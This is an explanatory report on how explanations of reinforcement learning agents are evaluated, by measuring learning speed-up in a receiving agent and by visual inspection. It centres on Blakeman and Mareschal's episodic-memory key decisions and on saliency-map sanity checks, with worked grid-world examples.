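# Evaluating explanations of reinforcement learning agents by learning speed-up and by visual inspection

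## Reinforcement learning agents, their explanations and two ways to judge them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards that follow its actions. Such agents play video games and control traffic lights. A neural network usually chooses their actions, and even the people who trained the network often cannot tell why it chooses them. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these choices.

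Researchers can judge an explanation of a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour in at least two ways. They can inspect it and decide whether it makes sense, or they can give it to a second agent that has not yet learned the task and measure how much faster or better that agent learns. *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022) uses both methods on the same explanations. The trained agent whose behaviour needs explaining is the sender, and the agent or person who gets the explanation is the receiver.

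### A small grid world

The simpler of the two tasks is a grid world, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The state is what the agent observes of its situation, here only the column and row of its square. The actions are up, down, left and right, and an agent that tries to leave the board stays where it is. Every action subtracts 0.05 from the agent's reward, reaching the goal adds 1, and stepping on a bad square subtracts 1. An episode, one run of the task, ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 1,000 steps.

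For example, suppose these rules apply to a board of ten columns and ten rows, with row 1 at the bottom. The agent starts at column 1, row 1, and the goal is at column 7, row 5. Four bad squares form a wall in column 4, from row 1 to row 4. One good route goes right twice, up four times and right four times, passing over the top of the wall. Its ten steps give a total reward of −0.50 and reaching the goal gives 1, so its return, the sum of its rewards, is 0.50. A ten-step route through the wall has a return of −0.50. A detour that avoids a bad square raises the return if it adds fewer than twenty steps. An agent that wanders until time runs out gets a return of −50 at best.

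Many algorithms also give later rewards less weight. Blakeman and Mareschal (2019), in *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning*, write the return in the standard form r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the good route is worth about 0.44. The sums below omit discounting.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent expects from there. It is 0.50 at the start of the good route and 0.95 one step from the goal. An action value is the total future reward the agent expects from taking a particular action in a state. At column 3, row 1, beside the wall, going up is worth 0.60 to an agent that acts well afterwards, going left is worth 0.50, and stepping right onto the bad square is worth −0.40. An agent that knew every action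 value would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

It has to learn them, though. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, the agent corrects its estimate Q after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are the state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.1. The first time the agent steps onto the goal, it receives a net reward of 0.95, which raises the estimate for that step to 0.095. The next time it reaches the square before the goal from one square further back, the estimate for that earlier step rises only to 0.0045, although its true value is 0.90. Because information about the goal spreads backwards this slowly, learning can take hundreds of episodes, and a few good hints about the middle of the route might save many of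 them.

For this board, the estimates fit in a table of 400 numbers that anyone could read. Such a table is impractical when the state is a video game screen, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. The network generalises from one state to similar ones, but its weights don't correspond to particular states, so a person can learn almost nothing by reading them.

Researchers track an agent's progress with a learning curve, a plot of return per episode against the number of episodes so far. The curve usually starts low, climbs and levels off. If an unaided agent first reaches a return of 0.40 after 500 episodes and an agent with an explanation reaches it after 300, the speed-up is 200 episodes. Speed-up doesn't measure the level at which the curve flattens, since an agent can learn quickly and still settle on a poor route. A single agent's curve is jagged, partly because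 agents explore by trying random actions, so experimenters average over several agents.

### What an explanation can look like

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by what they aim to explain. Of these works, 176 address the agent's whole policy, 90 address single actions, and only 13 address a particular sequence of actions.

The best-known way of explaining a single action is the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input said to have influenced the decision. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) produced these maps by blurring one small patch of a game screen at a time and measuring how much the network's scores for the possible actions changed. The patches that changed the scores most appear brightest. In the table-tennis game Pong, the map for a strong agent was bright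 around the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, but hardly at all around the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. In the grid world, a saliency map could mark only two numbers, because they are the agent's whole input.

A list of key decisions suits the grid world better. Each key decision is a state and an action identified as essential to how the sender solves the task, such as "at column 3, row 1, go up". Other summaries show short clips of behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 algorithm that Saulières describes, uses the agent's action values to find important states and shows each with the moments before and after it.

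A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, it might check whether the column is 3 or higher and then whether the row is below 5, and move the agent up if both are true. Some agents learn a tree as their policy from the start. In other work, a second program fits a tree to imitate a network, so the path through the tree explains the network's choice only to the extent that the tree matches the network.

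Finally, an explanation can be a plain sentence. One system in Saulières's survey recommends courses to students and justifies a recommendation by naming the later courses that the recommended course would let them take.

Blakeman and Mareschal distinguish explaining *what* the key decisions were from explaining *why* one of them was made. In their baking example, a person who is asked how to bake a cake lists the main steps and leaves out how to crack an egg. If asked why the recipe includes a raising agent, the same person describes a chemical reaction that releases carbon dioxide. The list of key decisions explains *what*. A saliency map is meant to explain *why*, one decision at a time, but it doesn't show which decisions mattered.

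Leaving out the egg is an example of selectivity, the human habit of naming only a few of an event's causes. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists selectivity among four major findings from a review of philosophy and psychology. One story used in psychology experiments describes a fatal car accident in a few paragraphs. It contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, yet people explaining the accident mention only a handful. They favour unusual causes. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals are the better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller co-wrote, adds that listeners can typically fill in the remaining causes themselves.

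In the grid world, the gap between the best and the worst action shows how much a decision matters. The choice matters little on the start square, where up and right are equally good and bumping into the edge wastes 0.05. Beside the wall, the gap is 1.00. Five of the ten decisions on the good route have a gap that large, four beside the wall and one directly above it. A selective explanation could keep those five and drop the others. A person would probably shorten it further, to "go over the top of the wall".

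### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

An explanation can be good in several senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models, insist on separating two of them. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the behaviour, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility as a further dimension. This report calls this usefulness, meaning the degree to which an explanation helps its receiver perform a stated task.

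Suppose someone explains the good route by saying that the agent turned upwards because it saw the wall ahead. This explanation is plausible and would help a newcomer to the board, but it is wrong because the agent observes only its column and row and cannot see a wall. If the experimenter removed the wall after training, the agent would follow the same policy and still turn upwards in the same place. A faithful explanation would be that the penalties shaped the policy during learning.

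The reverse case is a printout of every weight in the sender's network. It is completely faithful, but no person would find it convincing or learn the route from it. A receiver with an identical network could copy the weights and match the sender at once, so an explanation's usefulness depends on who receives it.

Suppose a route-planning program writes the list of key decisions without any input from the sender. Its list goes up the left-hand edge and then across, while the sender turned at column 3. Anyone comparing the two would reject the list as an explanation, but a receiver that followed it would collect the full 0.50. If the sender is half-trained and still goes through the wall, an accurate list of its decisions can look sensible because it heads straight for the goal, yet teach the receiver a bad route.

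Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but not at all faithful. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's opinion of an explanation nor their performance with it can establish that it is faithful.

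Experiments also find that improving one of these properties can worsen another, at least outside reinforcement learning. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that one way of training image models made them more robust to misleading shortcuts but made their explanations less faithful on the study's measure. Sun found a trade-off in language models between one aspect of faithfulness and agreement with the words that human annotators marked. These results rest on indirect tests, because nobody can observe a network's "reasoning" and compare the explanation with it.

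### The two methods

Visual inspection means judging an explanation by looking at it, without a numerical test. For a grid world, the researcher draws the key decisions on the grid and checks whether they trace a sensible route to the goal, whether any turn is missing and whether there are few enough of them to take in. This takes minutes and needs no second agent. It can also expose faults that nobody thought to test for. The judgement depends on what the viewer already believes about the task, so visual inspection is closely tied to plausibility.

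To measure speed-up, the experimenter trains one group of receivers with the explanation and another without it, then compares their learning curves. The speed-up is how much less experience a receiver needs to reach a given performance when it has the explanation. The result is a number, and other researchers can repeat the measurement. It measures the explanation's usefulness for one kind of receiver on one task, and the route planner's list above would score very well.

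Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations into three kinds, which helps to place the two ways of judging explanations. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, as when doctors make diagnoses with a system's help. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and measures a proxy for quality, such as how few features a model uses.

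Visual inspection is a borderline case of human-grounded evaluation, because a person judges the explanation, but that person is often the researcher and there is no task. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that much evaluation in the field relies on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", which they accept only as a reasonable first test. Asking people outside the research team is better. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, had participants rate whether explanations of agents helped them understand, satisfied them and contained enough information. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings capture users' opinions but don't show whether the explanation works in practice. Only 55 of the 238 works in Saulières's survey that fall squarely within the field included a user study.

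Measuring speed-up in a second agent is functionally-grounded evaluation, because no person takes part and learning speed serves as a proxy for explanation quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but also accept their use for methods that are not yet mature. Measuring speed-up in people is instead application-grounded, much like one of their examples, in which a homework-hint system is judged by how well students do on a test afterwards. Because the scheme is built around human understanding, it has no clear category for explanations whose only purpose is to train other agents, where the receiving agent is the real user and its learning is the real task.

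## How one agent's key decisions are extracted and given to another

Blakeman and Mareschal build the sender from a neural network and a small memory. After training, they read the list of key decisions from the memory. To find these decisions, they need only one episode and no second model, unlike an earlier method by Guo and colleagues, which finds important moments by fitting a second model to many recorded episodes.

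The sender's design, Complementary Temporal Difference Learning (CTDL), comes from the pair's earlier paper. It is based on a theory of the brain in which the neocortex learns slowly and generalises, while the hippocampus quickly stores separate experiences. The network corresponds to the neocortex and the memory to the hippocampus.

### A network with a small memory beside it

A network that generalises makes mistakes on exceptions to the rules it has learned. On the board from the previous section, moving right usually brings the agent closer to the goal. A network that has learned this will overrate the step right at column 3, row 1, which leads into the wall. The memory is meant to catch such cases.

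It is a self-organizing map, which in the grid world has 36 units arranged in a square. Each unit holds one state, called a memory, and its own value estimates. The memories start at random positions on the board. After every step, the algorithm finds the memory nearest to the state the agent has just left and moves it slightly towards that state.

The size of the shift depends on the network's temporal difference error, which is the gap between the value the network predicted and the better-informed estimate available one step later, like the bracketed term in the Q-learning formula. With Blakeman and Mareschal's settings, an error e shifts the memory by a fraction 0.01 × (exp(|e|) − 1) of the distance. An error of 0.1 therefore moves it about 0.1% of the way, and an error of 1 about 1.7%. Large errors also shift the memories in neighbouring units. Over many episodes, the memories gather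 around states that the network evaluates badly. Because each memory moves gradually, it can lie between two squares and doesn't record any single visit.

The stored values change much faster than the positions. One update can move a value 90% of the way to its new target. If a memory is exactly on the square before the goal, the agent's first step onto the goal raises the stored value from 0 to 0.855. In the earlier Q-learning example, the value in the table rose to only 0.095.

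The agent's final estimate V is a weighted average of the map's estimate and the network's:

V(s) = β V_map(s) + (1 − β) V_net(s)

β = exp(−d² / τ)

Here d is the straight-line distance between the current state and the nearest memory, and τ, which Blakeman and Mareschal set to 10, controls how quickly the weight β falls with distance. (Their earlier paper calls the weight η and keeps a separate value for each action in the grid world.) β is 1 at a memory, 0.90 one square away, 0.67 at two squares and 0.41 at three. It passes 0.5 at about 2.6 squares. The agent therefore relies mostly on the map when it is close to a memory and on the network when it is far from any memory.

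### From a test trial to a list

After training, the sender performs a test trial without learning. At each step, the experimenter records the nearest memory, its stored value, the action taken, and β.

Suppose the sender has learned the good route over the wall and its map has only four memories: A at column 2, row 3; B at column 3, row 3; C at column 3, row 6; and D at column 8, row 7. With τ at 10, the record of the trial looks like this.

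| Step | Column, row | Action | Nearest memory | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | right | A | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | right | A | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | up | B | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | up | B | 0.90 |
| 5 | 3, 3 | up | B | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3, 4 | up | B | 0.90 |
| 7 | 3, 5 | right | C | 0.90 |
| 8 | 4, 5 | right | C | 0.82 |
| 9 | 5, 5 | right | C | 0.61 |
| 10 | 6, 5 | right | D | 0.45 |

Pruning first keeps only the row with the highest β for each memory, which leaves steps 2, 5, 7 and 10. It then drops every entry with β below 0.5, because most of the value estimate there came from the network. This removes D and leaves three of the original ten decisions. They are, in the order the sender used them, "A, right", "B, up" and "C, right". Their stored values, if accurate, are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. A person could read the three decisions as "go right, then up, then right again".

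Each entry pairs a stored state with an action that the sender may have taken in a different state. For example, the sender never visited A, but the entry for A contains the action "right", which the sender took two squares below. This mismatch is harmless here because going right from A is also sensible, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that.

A higher threshold shortens the list. At 0.75, entry A disappears, and at 0.99 only "B, up" is left. Blakeman and Mareschal applied the same three thresholds to their second task, and the lists there also got shorter as the threshold rose. The threshold measures how close the sender came to a stored state. The turn above the wall drops out of the invented list because C lies one square off the route, even though a newcomer who only went up would miss the goal.

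In the second task, mountain car, a car with a weak engine sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to build up enough momentum to climb the right-hand hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the action is a force between −1 and 1. There are too many possible forces to compare one by one, so the version of CTDL for this task uses one network, the actor, to choose the force and another, the critic, to estimate values. The map contributes only to the value estimates.

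The memories therefore influence the actor during training, through the errors it learns from, but do not affect which force it chooses during the test trial. In the grid world, β measures how much a memory contributed to the values the agent compared before acting, whereas in mountain car a high β shows only that the car passed near a stored state. The case that the list is faithful, meaning that it contains memories the sender relied on, is therefore weaker in mountain car.

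### What the receiver does with the list

The receiver gets the list before its first episode. At every step, it calculates β between its current state and each entry. When β exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, the receiver takes the entry's action and uses the entry's value as its estimate for the current state. Otherwise, it acts and learns as usual. The rule needs only a list and a distance measure, so the receiver can use a different learning algorithm from the sender's.

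The action steers the receiver along the route before the receiver has learned anything, so it reaches the goal sooner. The value speeds up learning on neighbouring squares. Suppose a new Q-learning agent steps up from column 3, row 2 onto B, with α at 0.1 as before. Without the list, it estimates B at zero, so its first correction lowers the estimate for that step to −0.005. With B's value of 0.70 from the list, the first correction raises the estimate to 0.065. The list therefore gives the agent information about the goal in the middle of the board, even though the agent has never seen the goal.

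A short list of key decisions can control much of the receiver's behaviour. With τ at 10 and a threshold of 0.5, one entry in the middle of the board covers 21 squares. If the receiver always follows the closest entry, the three entries in the example determine nine of its ten moves, and it has to find only the last one itself. Blakeman and Mareschal describe the receiver as learning the actions between the key decisions, but how many actions are left to learn depends on the threshold. At 0.95, each entry in this example would cover only its own square.

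Several entries can also exceed the threshold at once. Blakeman and Mareschal write that the receiver then uses the one with the highest value, which could mean the highest β or the highest stored value estimate. On the invented board, a receiver that uses the highest β takes the good route. One that uses the highest stored value estimate favours entries further along the route, so it follows C too early, turns right at column 3, row 4 and hits the wall, for a return of −0.50.

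The receiver consults the same unchanging list in every episode, so its score late in training depends on both the receiver and the list. Only removing the list would show how well the receiver performs alone. A bad entry also keeps misleading the receiver after it has gathered enough experience to choose better without it. Blakeman and Mareschal call the entries a "rigid scaffold" and suggest that this rigidity may make the learned behaviour more stable.

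A receiver that is itself a CTDL agent can instead load the entries into its own map before learning begins and protect them from the shifts that would normally overwrite them. Their values then enter the weighted average from the first step. Their influence fades gradually with distance, whereas under the simpler rule it switches from full control to none at the threshold.

### Missing reasons and misleading distances

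The list gives actions without the reasons for them. For example, "At B, go up" doesn't mention the wall, the penalty or the goal. Someone who moved the wall couldn't tell from the list which entries were out of date.

Other methods supply part of what is missing. *STACHE* (2025) explains a single action by finding the nearby states in which the agent would act the same way and the smallest change that would make it act differently. For B, this might show that the sender goes up anywhere beside the wall and turns right once it reaches row 5. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains why a whole policy succeeds or fails by randomly perturbing the agent's actions, measuring the effect on total reward and fitting a simpler causal model to the results. Work on memory-based explanation has also continued with the Episodic Neighbor Algorithm,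 from *Episodic memories make goal directed action selection context-aware and explainable*, which builds a map from stored experiences and uses it to choose actions, so that related experiences can explain each choice.

The method also needs a state space in which distance reflects how similar two states are. Even on the board, distance can mislead. Column 3, row 3 and column 5, row 3 are two squares apart, which gives a β of 0.67, but the wall stands between them and the safe route takes six steps. At the first square the agent should go up to get around the wall, while at the second it has already passed the wall.

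When the parts of a state come in different units, the largest numbers dominate the distance. Blakeman and Mareschal found that velocities would dominate in another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, so they rescaled each variable to run from 0 to 1. The scale also changes what a threshold does, so the right threshold has to be worked out for each task. In mountain car, the car's position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 and its velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. In those units, with τ still at 10, β between any two possible states would be at least 0.72. A threshold of 0.5 would then prune nothing, and a receiver that used it would take all its actions from the list.

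Images are harder still, because two screens can differ by only a few pixels yet require opposite actions. Blakeman and Mareschal suggest passing images through a network that turns them into a more useful description before measuring distance. They also propose replacing distance with the successor representation, a prediction of which states the agent will soon visit, so that an entry would apply when the agent was likely to reach it. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes bisimulation metrics, under which two states are close if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar next states. With such a metric, states on opposite sides of the wall would not be treated as similar just because they are two squares apart.

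### Large errors and important decisions

CTDL stores states where the network made large errors, and Blakeman and Mareschal take these to be the task's key decision points. Their earlier maze experiments give this some support, since the errors and the important decisions lay in roughly the same places. On a board with a clear path straight up to the goal, an ordinary deep Q-network, which lacks CTDL's map of stored states, did better than CTDL. When they put bad squares in the way, CTDL did better, and its memories settled around the places where moving upwards was no longer a good choice. On 50 random boards, CTDL's performance dropped markedly when they stopped the errors from moving the memories.

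A large error does not necessarily mark an important decision. Suppose a square far from the wall pays +1 or −1 at random. Its average reward is zero, so it hardly matters whether the agent steps there, yet the network will be wrong by about 1 on every visit and a memory will keep moving towards it. Prioritized replay, which trains an agent more often on past experiences with large errors, has the same problem. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) introduced a variant that uses the expected error in a state to average out such noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an error can be large because the network cannot represent the right answer, and that a recorded error goes out of date as the network learns. Blakeman and Mareschal acknowledge that their tasks contained little randomness and expect CTDL to help less where there is more.

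Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, tested directly whether large errors mark useful experience by giving experiences with larger errors more weight during training. The agent learned faster in FrozenLake, a small grid world, but in LunarLander, a more complex task, it learned more slowly than an agent without this weighting, and its results varied more. Each result averages only three runs, and their learning algorithm trains on small batches of fresh experience, which they think made the noise worse. The finding doesn't carry over directly to CTDL, but it is a reason not to trust errors as a guide outside small grid worlds.

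Pruning deals with part of the problem. A memory stays where it is until a large error pulls it away, even if the network's error at that state has disappeared. The map can so contain states that were troublesome early in training but that the final policy never visits. The test trial filters these out, but it keeps unimportant states that lie on the route. For example, in the invented list, the gap between the best and the worst action was 1.00 where the sender recorded "B, up" but only 0.10 where it recorded "A, right", and both entries survive the usual threshold.

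A state's importance can also be measured by how much acting differently would change the outcome. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) selects the states where action values vary most. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) compared action values with the randomness of the policy and found action values more reliable, because training can make a policy random for reasons unrelated to the decision. Measures based on action values require accurate value estimates, but CTDL's design implies that the agent's estimates are worst in the states its map stores.

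More recent work tests the consequences of decisions by running the task again. *CARL* (2025) studied language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. At 294 states from 70 questions, Shen, Zhang and colleagues drew alternative actions from the agent's policy, let the agent finish each time and measured how much the final reward varied. The choice of action made almost no difference at over half of the states and a large difference at about 10%. This supports the idea that a short list can capture most of what matters. However, the measure considers only actions the agent might actually take. For example, the squares beside a wall would score zero for a fully trained grid-world agent because it never steps into the wall.

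*TrajEvolve* (2026) deletes a step, replays the rest and labels the step necessary if the task then fails. In a household task of putting a clean knife on a side table, this marked four steps spent searching the wrong drawers as redundant and kept the steps that found, cleaned and delivered the knife. On the good route over the wall, it would keep all ten steps, since leaving out any one makes the replay miss the goal by a square. The test removes detours, but it can't shorten a route that has none, as Blakeman and Mareschal's pruning is meant to do.

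## Judging an explanation by looking at it

Someone who inspects an explanation picks one or more examples, displays them, compares them with an idea of how the task should be done, and draws a conclusion. On the board with the wall, a researcher might draw one sender's three key decisions on the grid, see that they lead over the top of the wall, and conclude that the explanation is good.

Errors can enter at every step. Another sender might have produced a worse list. The drawing includes the wall and the goal, which are not in the list, so a viewer can work out a route from the board alone. The sender may have learned something other than what the researcher has in mind. Even if the marks lie on a sensible route, they may not show the decisions that mattered.

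### The figures in the 2022 experiment

Blakeman and Mareschal trained 12 senders for 1,000 episodes on two grid worlds. Their main figure shows the start, goal and bad squares of each grid world, with a star for every memory that survived pruning. They concluded from looking at the stars that the surviving memories included the essential decisions for each grid world and left out the less important ones.

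For mountain car, they trained 50 senders. This figure plots the car's position against its velocity. A dashed line follows the car through a test trial, stars mark the memories, and the action appears above each star, in larger type for a stronger force. Both trials come from the same sender, but they differ because the car starts at a random point and the sender chooses its actions partly at random. In one trial the car starts nearer the goal, and a single push backwards gives it enough momentum to climb the hill. In the other it starts further away and has to cross the valley more times.

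These pictures support the modest claims that the lists are short and that a person can read them and follow the stars to the goal. The mountain car figure also shows that one sender can produce different lists for different starting points, which a single example could not have shown.

They cannot show that the omitted steps were unimportant. Any few steps from a successful trial, taken in order, lie on a route that reaches the goal. The ten-step route on the invented board contains 120 different sets of three steps, and a viewer will see a sensible route in every one. For example, steps 1, 6 and 9 were picked arbitrarily, yet they look like a good summary: "at column 1, row 1, go right", "at column 3, row 4, go up" and "at column 5, row 5, go right".

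The pictures also can't show that the marked memories drove the behaviour. The mountain car sender doesn't use its memories to choose a force, yet a star on its plot looks as meaningful as one on the grid.

The main figures show only the best sender for each task. In the grid worlds, this was the one with the highest reward on a test trial, with reward during training as the tie-breaker. The choice didn't depend on how the lists looked, so it isn't cherry-picking in the usual sense, but a good route is easier to make sense of than a poor one. The supplement shows the lists of all 12 senders for each grid world, so readers can check whether the best one is typical. But it also prints each sender's rewards beside its list and highlights the best sender in red, so readers know which list ought to look good before they have judged any. There is no such gallery for the 50 mountain car senders.

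A list that looks unreasonable would be hard to interpret too. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) stress that an explanation may look unreasonable because the model learned something unreasonable or because the explanation method failed. A star that points into the wall could accurately reflect what a half-trained sender learned. It could also be a by-product of the extraction procedure, which can pair a memory with an action the sender took a square or two away.

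### Faults that inspection has exposed

Looking at explanations has nevertheless revealed faults that an agent's score and behaviour did not. In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues planted a fault by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each game screen. The brightness of these pixels showed which action an expert agent would most probably take. One set of agents learned to copy the expert from these screens, while a control set learned from screens with random hint pixels and so had to use the game itself. By the end of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps of the two sets differed clearly in all three games tested.

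They then surveyed 31 students, who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The students were asked which agent had the more robust strategy; 11 chose the control agent and 15 chose the one that relied on the hints. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the agent that relied on the hints. Five could not tell either time. Every student saw the plain videos first, so part of the improvement may have come from watching them a second time. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students did not give the right answer, although the cue was a row of dots in a fixed place.

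This experiment is convincing because the researchers had put the cue there themselves and could check the maps against it. That is rarely possible with an ordinary agent.

The same paper also describes a fault that nobody had planted. Several half-trained agents in the maze game MsPacman played badly, and their maps were bright along the corridors but not on the ghosts that the player must avoid. This led the researchers to check the rewards, where they found no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost. The maps did not prove that the missing penalty caused the bad play. A test written in advance would have pointed to the problem only if it had included a question about ghosts.

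### Pictures that survive a scrambled network

A saliency map can help find such faults only if it depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for several popular methods used on image classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture. They made a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and made another map. In the main version, they replaced the weights layer by layer, from the output back to the input, to see how the map changed as the network lost what it had learned.

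Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed as they should. The plain gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's score, while GradCAM uses a late layer of the network. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative influences while tracing the score back to the pixels, stayed the same however much of the network was random. So did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM.

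The results were more confusing for integrated gradients and a simpler related method, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient. After Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of layers, a bird was still recognisable in the maps, but by one numerical measure the maps had lost their similarity to the originals almost at once.

The multiplication explains how both can be true. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have brightness 0, 0.9 and 0, and their gradients in the trained network are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.8. The products are 0, −0.45 and 0. After scrambling, the gradients might be −0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives products of 0, 0.36 and 0. The middle pixel now counts in favour of the network's answer instead of against it. But a picture that shows only the size of each product looks much the same, because the dark pixels stay at zero whatever their gradients are. The viewer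 recognises the shape of the input and mistakes it for the network's reasoning.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Yet their Guided Backpropagation maps still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, and someone who saw only the map could easily have accepted it as an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

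*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the earlier results for particular methods, arguing that they depend on the images used. Its experiments used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed. This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but not the case against trusting appearances, because a method's maps can look equally convincing whether or not it passes on the images at hand.

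Passing the scrambling test also doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the weights and still describe their effect wrongly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier, finds that its maps change a great deal, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

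*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) ran the same check on reinforcement learning agents that played Pacman, averaging the results over 1,000 game states. The maps depended on the learned weights, but not enough on those in the last layers, where the network turns what it has detected into values for particular actions. The maps could therefore show roughly which parts of the screen the network used, but were poor at showing why it preferred one action to another.

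A similar check would suit Blakeman and Mareschal's stars. It would take a trained sender's successful trial on the ten-by-ten board and pair each step with the nearest of 36 memories, scattered at random as they are before training. Nearly every step would have a memory close enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.5, and every entry would take its action from the successful trial. The stars would still follow the good route to within a square or so, and a viewer who approved of the real picture might well approve of this one, even though the stars' positions would contain nothing the sender had learned.

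### Claims tested by altering the game

Even an accurate picture can lead a viewer to a false claim. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collects 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 equate the bright areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also include a proposed explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with a further experiment. Some would have been almost impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

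Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects and change the score. Strong Breakout agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks and send the ball up behind them. One agent's saliency map was bright at the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel was less salient when it was on the left and more salient when it was on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so the claim that it aims at tunnels in general failed. The original map may still have described that one frame fairly.

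Their second case came from Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. Perhaps the agent used the score to track its position in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and averaged the results over 50 samples for each change. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original pattern. The agent depended on the display in some way, but the saliency map gave almost no indication of how much.

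The last claim was that Amidar agents watch for nearby enemies. It was based on videos in which close enemies seemed brighter. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, so close enemies were at most slightly brighter. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero.

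Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but do not explain it on their own. They recommend stating each claim in a fixed form that names the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. For the board with the wall, the claim might be that the sender relies on memory B to recognise that it is beside the wall, and therefore goes up. An experimenter could test this by deleting B from the sender's map and rerunning the trial to see whether the sender now steps into the wall, then doing the same with a memory that pruning removed. If both deletions make equally little difference, the star at B does not mark a memory of special importance.

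### What other viewers learn from pictures

So far, the people looking at these explanations have mostly been the researchers themselves. Two larger studies showed visual explanations of agents to outsiders and scored what the outsiders understood.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed 124 people with no training in AI an agent playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. One group saw only the game. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw the game with both. Reward bars break down the agent's prediction for each action into types of reward, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list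 of the agent's actual principles.

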